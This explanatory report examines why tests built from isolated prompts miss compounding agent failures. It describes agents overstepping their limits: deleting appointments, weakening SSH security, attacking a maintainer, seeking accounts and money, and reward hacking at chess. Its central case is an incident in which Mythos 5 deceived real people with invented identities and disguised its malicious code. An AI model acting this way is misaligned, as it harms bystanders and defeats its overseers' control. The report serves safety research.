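# Nonlinear failures of AI agents and why tests built from isolated prompts miss them

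## What is an AI agent, and what makes some of its failures nonlinear?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions with tools, seeing the results and choosing again. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can only answer. Tools let it search the web, edit files, send email or change a calendar. People use agents to write software, gather research, handle customer requests and operate ordinary desktop programs.

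An AI agent can respond to an ordinary request with a series of steps that each look reasonable on their own, and still produce a harmful result the user would have forbidden. For years developers mainly tested language models one prompt at a time. Such tests can miss these failures, which arise from how the steps depend on one another and combine.

Experts do not agree on what counts as an agent. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of more than 40 specialists and find several competing definitions. Some are based on tool use, some on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some also require continual learning. The paper suggests treating agency as a matter of degree. For studying failures, the label matters less than the loop in which the model works.

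### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop for Codex, the software agent made by OpenAI. It works the same way on an everyday task. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "plan my day efficiently", and whose agent then cancels a doctor's appointment. The steps might go like this:

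1. The user types the request, which is the goal. Software around the model adds standing instructions, the date and a description of each available tool (read the calendar, edit the calendar, send email). It passes all of this to the model as a prompt.
2. The model produces a short plan and a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, here to read today's calendar.
3. The software carries out the call and appends the result to the prompt: four meetings scattered through the day, and a doctor's appointment at 11.
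4. The model receives the longer prompt and chooses again. It settles on clearing the late morning for uninterrupted work, and calls the tool that deletes the 11 o'clock entry.
5. The software deletes the entry and appends a confirmation. The model then moves two meetings to the afternoon, one call at a time.
6. The model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call, and the loop stops. The message reports three free hours before lunch.

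Clearing the late morning is a *subgoal*, an intermediate aim that the agent sets itself in order to reach the user's goal. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, permissions and instructions. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, and its *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The calendar agent's closing message is true but incomplete, because the outcome also includes a cancelled appointment.

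Each pass through the loop builds on all the earlier ones. In Codex, as Bolin points out, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the model's next choice depends on text that includes its own previous choices and their results. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that condenses the history, and the model bases its later choices on that list.

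The agent's actions also change the world it observes next. After the deletion, the agent will find no doctor's appointment if it reads that day's calendar again. The harness limits how far such changes can reach, though not always evenly. Codex confines its own command-running tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits. The same model can therefore be safe in one harness and dangerous in another, so Anthropic treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and the harness together.

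### Predicting failures from separate prompts

An *isolated-prompt test* gives the model one input, scores one output, and carries nothing over to the next test. Anthropic calls this a single-turn evaluation and describes it as the main method for evaluating earlier language models. One test for the calendar agent might give the model a request to delete a colleague's meetings and check that it asks for permission first. Another might give it a crowded day's schedule and have it identify the entries that clash. These tests cost little to run, and developers can repeat thousands of them after every change to a model.

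To turn the results into a prediction, a tester sorts the inputs into kinds. Let *fᵢ* be the failure rate that the tester measures on inputs of kind *i*, and let *wᵢ* be the share of real use that this kind makes up, so that the shares add to one. The predicted failure rate is the weighted sum

F = Σ wᵢfᵢ

Suppose that 80% of inputs only ask about the calendar, 15% add an entry and 5% delete one, and that the model fails on 0.1%, 1% and 4% of them respectively. Then F = 0.0008 + 0.0015 + 0.0020 = 0.0043, or about four failures per thousand inputs. We can call this practice *linear testing*. Each kind of input contributes its own term, independent of the others, so halving the failure rate on deletions lowers F by 0.001. The method is appealing largely because a team can find which kind of input adds most to F, fix those failures and know how much F will fall.

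This is sound statistics for a program that answers single, unconnected questions, provided that the sample is fair. But F is a rate per input, and an agent's user cares about whole runs, each of which may contain dozens or hundreds of inputs that the loop itself has assembled. Using F to predict how whole runs will go requires three assumptions.

*Additivity* is the assumption that a whole run is harmful only if some single step in it is harmful. It justifies looking for harm one step at a time. The assumption fails if, for example, the calendar agent emails a client to offer a call at three o'clock, when the user is free, and later moves the doctor's appointment to the same time, which the calendar still shows as empty. A grader who saw either action alone would pass it, but together they double-book the user.

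*Independence* is the assumption that the chance of failure at a step does not depend on what happened earlier. It lets a tester measure a failure rate *fᵢ* on a fresh prompt and apply it to the fortieth step of a run. But the prompt at the fortieth step contains the previous thirty-nine steps. If the agent misread the date at the second step, it may make every later edit on the wrong day, even if it makes no new mistakes.

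*Coverage* is the assumption that the situations in the test suite represent those the agent will meet. It concerns the list of kinds and the weights *wᵢ*. Once a product has users, testers can sample their requests. Intermediate situations, such as half-rearranged calendars, partly written files and abandoned plans, are much harder to sample because they do not exist until the agent creates them.

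### Two grades of nonlinearity

An agent's failures are *nonlinear* when the failure rate of whole runs is not a weighted sum of the failure rates on separately tested inputs. The term describes how the parts combine, not the mathematics inside the model. Agents can also do better than the sum predicts. For example, an agent can read a tool's error message and try again, so a run may succeed despite a mistake that an isolated-prompt test would count as a failure.

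When nonlinearity is mild, a run's failure rate can still be calculated from the failure rates of its steps, but adding them can give the wrong answer even if all three assumptions hold. If each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what came before, and one failed step makes the whole run fail, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Anthropic applies the same multiplication to repeated attempts at a task, calculating that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Its chance of at least one failure is therefore about 58%, whereas adding the three failure rates would give 75%. A tester can correct this error by changing the formula, without needing a new kind of test.

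In the more serious grade, steps interact or the agent creates situations that nobody tested. No formula can then predict the failure rate from the test results, because they lack the necessary information. For example, one calendar agent might reread the calendar before every edit while another relies on its first reading. A test with one input and one output gives neither agent an occasion to read twice, so they can have identical scores on every prompt in the suite. In real use, where a colleague may change a meeting halfway through the run, they will fail at different rates. Those rates can't be calculated from *fᵢ* and *wᵢ*, because both agents can have the same values.

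"Nonlinear failure" is a description with no settled technical meaning in work on AI agents, though other writers describe similar problems. Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes can "propagate and compound". Tabassi and colleagues warn that agents working over long periods accumulate state from their prior actions and compound errors. Ghosh and colleagues treat safety as an emergent property, arising from the interaction of models, tools and data in a particular setting. "Compound" can mean two things, which call for different remedies. Many independent risks of error can accumulate over a long task, which is the milder problem, or one error can make the next more likely, which is more serious.

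### Linear and systemic models of accidents

Engineers who study accidents have argued over the same distinction for decades, mostly about aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, starts with the traditional way of handling complexity, which is to break a system into components, examine each alone, and combine the results. For example, one can find the weight of a complicated object by weighing its pieces and adding the results, because each piece weighs the same on the scale as it does in the object.

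They list the conditions under which the procedure is valid for other properties. The components must operate independently and behave the same when examined alone as they do within the whole. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and it must be possible to examine the interactions two at a time. These conditions are closely related to independence and coverage, and the agent loop fits them poorly because it is a feedback loop by design.

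Accident models based on decomposition describe an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. An analyst can estimate the probability of each event and put a barrier between any two of them. Leveson (2004) proposed an alternative but accepted that such models work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems. In *Modelling of failures*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2007) made a similar point about event trees, which are diagrams that branch at each component according to whether it works or fails. He wrote that in an event tree "everything is predictable and there are no surprises".

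*Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) sorts accident models into three families. Simple linear models follow one chain of causes. Complex linear models combine several failures, as in the "Swiss cheese" model, where an accident happens when the holes in successive layers of defence line up. Systemic models don't require that anything has failed. Among these, Hollnagel's own model attributes accidents to unexpected combinations of normal variations in how people and equipment perform, and Leveson's attributes them to inadequate control over the interactions between parts. These families don't match the two grades above exactly. Hollnagel counts an event tree as linear even though the analyst multiplies probabilities along its branches, so his "linear" includes the mild grade, and only the serious grade corresponds to his systemic models.

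Leveson and Thomas illustrate the systemic case with the car ferries of Washington state, where an anti-theft device and a ferry each worked as intended but together caused a failure. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

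Another of their cases involves software that chooses how to achieve a goal. During a planned test, a navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the weapons software followed a rule to substitute a better-placed missile and fired a live one from another position. Apparently nobody involved knew about the rule. In an MIT thesis, Thomas calls events like these "component interaction accidents", which can happen when a system operates exactly as designed. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so they show that such accidents occur but not how often.

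Leveson and Thomas object to assigning failure probabilities to conventional software because it does not fail at random. The parallel with AI agents is imperfect here, since a language model's output does vary between attempts at the same prompt. This helps testers, who can measure a failure rate *fᵢ* for that prompt through repeated trials. It remains doubtful whether the same rate holds inside a run, and unclear how testers should use it.

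Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about what should replace the chain-of-events model of accidents. In *Safety-III*, Leveson dismisses Hollnagel's later proposal to learn from "things that go right" as too vague to use, and adds that continued success is evidence only about the conditions a system has already encountered. The same limit applies to a perfect score on a test suite. But neither wants to stop studying a system's parts separately. Leveson presents systems theory as an addition to decomposition, and Hollnagel and Speziali conclude that no method is best for all accidents and that simple methods suit simple systems. A philosophical review, *Accident Causation Models*, judges systemic models superior for redesigning a system but argues for keeping the linear ones too. By the same reasoning, isolated prompts are still a sensible way to look for failures that appear in a single response,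 such as dangerous instructions or a false statement about a medicine.

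## How does a harmless goal lead an agent to a harmful subgoal?

A user tells an agent what result to produce and leaves most of the steps to the agent. Along the way, the agent may adopt a subgoal that the user would have refused, even though the user meant no harm. We can call this *overreach*, which means that an agent pursuing the user's goal takes an action the user didn't authorise, without an attacker being involved.

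### From instruction to subgoal

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague the quarterly sales report before noon. Overreach could develop like this:

1. The instruction omits constraints. The report lists customers by name and must stay inside the company, but the user doesn't mention this because any employee would know it.
2. The agent fills the gap with subgoals of its own: find the latest version, find the colleague's address, deliver the file.
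3. It ranks the possible ways to deliver the file by how likely they are to get the job done. Attaching it to an email comes first.
4. An obstacle removes that route. The mail server rejects the file because it is too large.
5. The agent substitutes another route. It uploads the report to a file-sharing site and emails a link that anyone can open.

Simple arithmetic shows why the problem may not appear until the fourth step. Let P be the chance that an option achieves the goal, and C the harm from its side effects, on a scale where achieving the goal is worth 1. The user would prefer the option with the highest P − C. The agent chooses the option with the highest P − λC, where λ is its concern for side effects (0 means none, and 1 means as much as the user has).

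| Option | P | C | P − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the file to an email | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Upload it and send a public link | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ask the user what to do | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

While email works, attaching the file scores highest at every value of λ, so careful and careless agents behave alike. If the server rejects the attachment, the user would want the agent to ask, but the agent will upload the file instead if 0.90 − 0.60λ is greater than 0.60 − 0.05λ, which is true for λ below about 0.55. Even an agent with half the user's concern for side effects would publish the customer list. A tester who tried the request only with working email couldn't tell which agents would do this.

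The numbers are only illustrative. A language model does not calculate such scores but chooses by habits learned in training, which include some regard for side effects. The arithmetic still helps distinguish several things that can go wrong. The instruction may fail to convey C, the agent may have too many options, or an obstacle may remove the best one. Some options, such as gaining more access, also have a high P for almost any goal.

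### Missing constraints

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate an ordinary desktop computer. They searched for overreach by repeatedly running harmless tasks with slight changes in wording, and found hundreds of cases.

In one case, a user asks the agent to set up an account with restricted privileges. This requires changing the configuration of SSH, a standard program for logging in to a computer remotely. Changing the settings for only the new user would be enough, but the agent turns on password logins for the whole machine. Passwords are less secure than the alternatives, so the agent makes the entire system easier to attack while carrying out a request to limit access.

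The reworded request was still harmless but slightly ambiguous, and the agent took the system-wide change to be part of the task. It had met no obstacle, and nothing else in the environment pushed it towards the change. A human administrator would probably have followed the professional rule of changing as little as possible. When Jones and colleagues grouped their successful cases by theme, they found that agents do not reliably follow such rules when the instruction leaves them out. The rules include preserving data, limiting the scope of changes and granting no more privileges than a task needs. Vague requests to clean up files, for example, led agents to delete too much.

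Longer instructions can help, but they can't specify a task completely. The user would have to list every relevant rule and expectation, and people use ordinary language to avoid that work. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relays media reports of an Australian who asked an agent to reserve a place in an early morning gym class. The agent reportedly broke into the gym's system and removed someone else's reservation. Few people would think to forbid that in advance. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares such agents to a genie, which may grant a wish in a way nobody expected.

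### Delegated control

An agent can also overreach because its user or developer has left it too many decisions or given it tools with too much access. Jones and colleagues treat this separately from missing constraints, which can be fixed with clearer instructions about what to avoid. The remedy here is to narrow the agent's permissions, which limits the damage even if the agent misunderstands.

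Wide access can also mislead an agent about what it is allowed to do. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its own models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network and the company's name matched the fictional target's.

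Anthropic then reran the model from points within the original run, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model went ahead significantly less often. For this model at least, a missing constraint and excessive access had together led to the attack, and supplying the constraint removed much of the problem.

### Obstacles

Persistence is a large part of an agent's value. If a program fails to install, the user wants the agent to try another version without asking for help. The same habit is dangerous when the obstacle is a deliberate limit, such as a locked folder or a refusal, because the agent may treat it as another technical problem to get around.

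Other people's decisions can be obstacles too. Anthropic (2026), in a review of agents' misbehaviour in simulations, describes a real case in which an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The library's volunteer maintainer rejected the change, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to reverse the decision. Contributing code is a harmless goal, and a test in which the maintainer accepted the change would have given the agent no reason to attack anyone.

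Obstacles make it especially doubtful that tests cover the situations an agent will face. A test suite may include a request to contribute code but omit the rejection, full mailbox or expired password that will change how the agent ranks its options.

### Instrumental convergence

More access, money or information would help with almost any task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro built a general argument on this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the thesis of instrumental convergence.

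A competent agent prefers actions that raise its chance of reaching its goal. For a very wide range of goals, that chance is higher if the agent stays in operation, keeps the same goal, reasons better, and has better technology and more resources. Competent agents with very different goals will therefore tend to seek these same conditions, unless something counteracts the tendency. Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and it would acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

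In symbols, a subgoal *s* is convergent if P(G | *s*) > P(G | not *s*) for most of the goals G that an agent might have. The inequality shows that *s* makes G more likely, but not by how much. Administrator access would add almost nothing to an agent's chance of booking a restaurant table, and trying to get it would take time and might fail. We can therefore predict that when agents overreach, they will tend to seek accounts, passwords, permissions, money and information, but we can't predict how often they will overreach or whether a particular agent will do so on a particular task.

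The argument also does not imply that an agent wants power for its own sake, since the resources are only a means. Nor can we use it to predict which route an agent will take, and Bostrom warned that a capable agent might find ways we had not thought of. Both authors also described idealised agents that pursue a goal very consistently. Language models learn from human writing and then from further training, and either may strengthen or weaken the tendency to seek resources.

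One of Anthropic's four incidents fits the direction predicted by instrumental convergence well. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get an account on a public software repository. The account required an email address, the email address required a phone number, and the phone number required money, which the model tried to find. None of these subgoals was in the task. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the incidents, which also fits the idea that resources were only a means. This support is limited because the exercise was to break into a computer, so seeking access was already part of the work. Instrumental convergence does not explain the SSH case, since the agent gained nothing by weakening the machine's login security.

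### Telling overreach from mistakes, attacks and misuse

Jones and colleagues define an *unintended behaviour* as unsafe agent behaviour that departs from the user's intentions and arises from harmless instructions and surroundings, without manipulation by an attacker. This is narrower than overreach, which need not be unsafe. "Unintended" refers to the user's intentions, and the agent may well have acted deliberately.

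They set four criteria, all of which the SSH case meets:

- The behaviour departs from the user's intent. The user wanted to restrict one account. The request did not state this limit formally, so a judge has to infer it from the wording and from ordinary security practice.
- All the inputs are harmless. The request was legitimate, and nobody had planted anything on the computer.
- The behaviour is unsafe, because it violates a safety constraint that someone stated or would reasonably expect. Here it weakened the protection of the whole system.
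- The behaviour is goal-directed. The agent decided that the task required a system-wide change and worked to make it.

The criteria separate the SSH case from other events that might leave a computer in a similar state.

| Event | Departs from user's intent | Harmless inputs | Unsafe | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent weakens all logins to set up one account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
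| The agent means to save a file but clicks "Delete" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent weakens logins for a user who wants to break in | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The definition also covers a series of harmless-looking steps that lead to an unsafe result together, so it does not depend on additivity.

The last criterion is the hardest to apply. Jones and colleagues use it to exclude errors that more capable models will probably stop making, such as clicking the wrong button. But the SSH agent also erred, by misreading what the task required. Under their criteria, an error is a failure of alignment if the agent misunderstood the user, and a plain mistake if it only carried out the task badly. Yet a more capable model might also misunderstand its users less often. To classify an error, a judge usually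 has to read the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) gives the main account of its best-documented case of overreach by agents, which happened during a "capture the flag" exercise. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models on two such networks.

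In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

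In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The run lasted more than 34 hours, according to a timeline from the institute's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). In other cases, agents sent harmful files to real people or left material that later agents found and used. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They have found no resulting harm outside the test.

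UK AISI concludes that the agents acted this way in order to complete the exercise. Nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. The institute's explanation involves most of the sources described above:

- No instruction ruled out deceiving people or using the open internet for the attack. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.
- The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, in order to measure the models' full abilities.
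- The exercise was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope.

The accounts and identities the agents created are also the kind of resource one would expect from instrumental convergence. Because all these conditions were present together, the incident cannot show how much each contributed.

UK AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The models are not publicly available in the configurations it tested. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It announced tighter internet controls and live monitoring in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), and said it could resume most of its evaluations.

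### The dispute over the incident

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the idea that the agents went rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She sees an old problem in machine learning, where a system finds a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but violates what the designers wanted. She argues that talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. Willison likewise finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the disabled filters.

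The prompt's wording gives this view some support. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier read the full prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. One of his readers quotes a line that tells the agent not to give up if its first approach fails, but to try different methods and tools. The instruction thus encouraged agents to look for other routes and left them to infer which ones were off limits.

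Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. He told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this and still have not managed it. He is less certain whether such behaviour is inevitable, and thinks the science is too immature to show that it is.

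AISI found that in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended. The misconfigured prompts therefore can't be the whole explanation, which counts against the simplest version of Mitchell's objection. But the exercise was still difficult, so the agent may not have found the intended solution in those runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence from a larger follow-up experiment by AISI. The researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each asking the agent to hack a stated target, and started the agent with a summary of failed attempts. They then measured the share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate varied widely across the eight models. It was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus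 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in a test of alignment, which may explain some of their restraint. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but it, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mainly cited practical difficulties when they held back. These models might take the harmful route more often if it were easier or if they were more skilled. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

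Mitchell's objection explains why the agents attacked computers. It explains less well why some of them acted against people the task never mentioned, while others with the same kind of task did not. Human choices made this behavior possible, but whether an agent engaged in it depended heavily on the model.

### Mistake or deliberate step?

Mythos 5 may have sincerely mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character, or it may have chosen to deceive a stranger it knew was real. Its chain of thought contains evidence for both. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but appears to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the exercise.

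Anthropic has already retracted one judgement based on its models' stated reasoning. In July 2026 it wrote that its models seemed to have attacked real targets in its own incidents because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic decided that the models' statements were too weak a basis for that conclusion. Jones and colleagues also describe stated reasoning as an imperfect proxy. Some agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, give no explicit reasoning, so the researchers had to judge Operator by its actions alone.

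A better method is to change the agent's evidence and see whether its actions change. Järviniemi and colleagues took the most serious run and stopped it just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the condensed history the agent would continue from, adding up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the agent continue in a simulation. In a separate branch, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

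Once the prompt had about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do real harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

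Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the model's reasoning about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would allow it to finish the task.

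Evidence from Anthropic's incident suggests that the bias develops within a run. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from that run, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. The same model interpreted the same evidence differently depending on what had come before, which directly violates independence. A tester who used those results as isolated prompts would have overestimated the agent's judgement.

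Nobody has established what causes this biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training has rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them complete a task, though they call their evidence relatively indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning during training, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests the training tasks do not directly encourage it.

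Motivated reasoning is neither clearly a mistake nor clearly a deliberate step. The agent may not represent the harm clearly when it acts, but its errors are too consistent to look like accidental slips. In such cases, it is better to apply the fourth criterion by asking what the agent would do with clearer information. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that it lacked authorisation, so ignorance of the limits explains a good part of its behaviour, but it explains much less of Mythos 5's. In the SSH case, the equivalent experiment would be to tell the agent that all other accounts must keep their current login settings, and then see whether it still changes them.

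## How often do agents overstep on ordinary tasks?

The agents in the AISI incident were trying to break into computers, which few users ask an agent to do. Most people want help with emails, files, settings and software. Researchers measure how often agents overstep on this kind of work by counting the share of runs in which it happens. Published rates range from under 1% to over 80%, and they depend heavily on the tasks researchers choose. Some researchers build a temptation into each task, and others reword a task until the agent fails.

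### How much the wording matters

Jones and colleagues, who found the SSH case, built a program called AutoElicit to search for such failures automatically. They started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a set of tests for agents that operate a desktop computer. Some tasks use the basic programs of the Ubuntu operating system, such as its file manager. Others combine several applications, such as an office suite and an email program. The search has two stages:

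1. A language model examines a task and the state of the computer. It proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and a slight rewording that makes the harm more likely. Three other models score each proposal. The program keeps a rewording only if it is still a realistic and harmless request that doesn't direct the agent towards the harm. This stage produced 361 starting points.
2. The agent carries out the reworded task. One model summarises the run from screenshots, and another judges whether the agent caused harm and how severe it was. If there was no harm, a model uses this feedback to revise the wording, and the agent tries again. The program allows up to ten rounds.

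The table gives the share of starting points that led to harm when GPT-5 revised the wording.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Multi-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. They tested Opus on a random sample of 120 starting points to save money and did not apply this filter, so its higher figures are not directly comparable.

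These percentages measure how often a persistent search succeeds, and repetition alone could account for part of that success. Suppose an agent had a 10% chance of causing harm on every attempt, whatever the wording. It would complete five attempts without harm 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and cause harm at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Five runs without harm therefore don't prove that the original task was safe, or that the new wording caused the harm.

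A second experiment avoids most of this problem because it keeps the wording fixed. Jones and colleagues took 117 rewordings that human reviewers had confirmed caused harm in Haiku or Opus, and gave each one to seven other agents three times. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the rewordings caused harm in at least one of the three runs. If every rewording were equally risky, the chance of harm in a single run would be about 13% to 23%. The agents came from several developers, so the weakness is not limited to one model. But the researchers chose these rewordings because they had already caused harm, and a user's own phrasing would usually be less dangerous.

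The automatic judge also overstates the problem somewhat. Three researchers checked a sample of its verdicts and upheld 79.5% of those that reported harm and 98% of those that reported none. The judge overstated harm most in a further test of Opus 4.5, which used the starting points that had led to the worst harms in Haiku. On operating-system tasks, the judge found harm from 93.3% of these starting points, and the researchers confirmed it for 56.7%.

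In a small experiment with a newer model, adding one definition changed how often the model used a chess program. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a repeat of a test described in the prompt as measuring "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. The first prompt was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. A tester could report a rate of 100% or 0% for the same model on almost the same task, depending on whether the definition was included.

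### Overstepping when a shortcut is available

Another approach is to keep the wording fixed and give the agent an opportunity to overstep. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 such tasks in seven domains, including finance, office work and cloud computing. Every task can be finished within the user's limits but also offers a tempting shortcut outside them. In one, the user asks the agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record supplied is enough to write it, but the agent can also look through private customer records and search a manager's mailbox to add detail to the draft.

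Cao and colleagues define an agent's limits as B = (D, T, S, H), where D is the data it may access, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task, and H how long it may keep working. They count a run as overreach if even one action goes outside any of these limits. A program finds such actions by comparing every tool call with a prepared list. This makes the count consistent, but the program will miss overreach that is not on the list and harm from a combination of permitted actions.

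The researchers tested 13 models and collected 25,207 runs. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. These rates are high partly by design. Most tasks contain six opportunities to overstep, and the researchers tried every task on two models before accepting it. If the models overstepped in fewer than two of the eight trial runs, the researchers revised the task or sent it for human review. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

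Agents could usually have avoided overstepping. In 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one of eight models completed the task within the limits in at least one run. This doesn't prove that every model could have done so. A human reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. That sample is small, but it suggests that some tasks may have been hard to complete without overstepping.

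In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead started from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, documented in sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers. They turned each case into a task with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that the instruction did not authorise. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to produce 242 more tasks, for a total of 286.

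The researchers ran every task with four models, three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of them. The rate for each combination ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Both models used the same harness at high effort, so the difference comes from the models.

Some of the tasks contain malicious instructions from a third party, which this report's definition of overreach excludes. Leaving those tasks out would probably not lower the rate, because in a controlled comparison agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious ones (17.6%).

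Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% is much lower than the rates Cao and colleagues found in the most capable models. The two studies used different models, but a likelier reason for the gap is that Zhang and colleagues did not require trial agents to go wrong on a task before accepting it. Still, all their tasks derive from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so 19.2% is the rate in situations known to be risky. Most of what people ask agents to do is probably less risky.

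### What agents do when they overstep

The most common form of overreach is collecting too much information. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accessed data it had no permission to use in about 45% of its runs and broke each of the other three kinds of limit in 13% to 15%.

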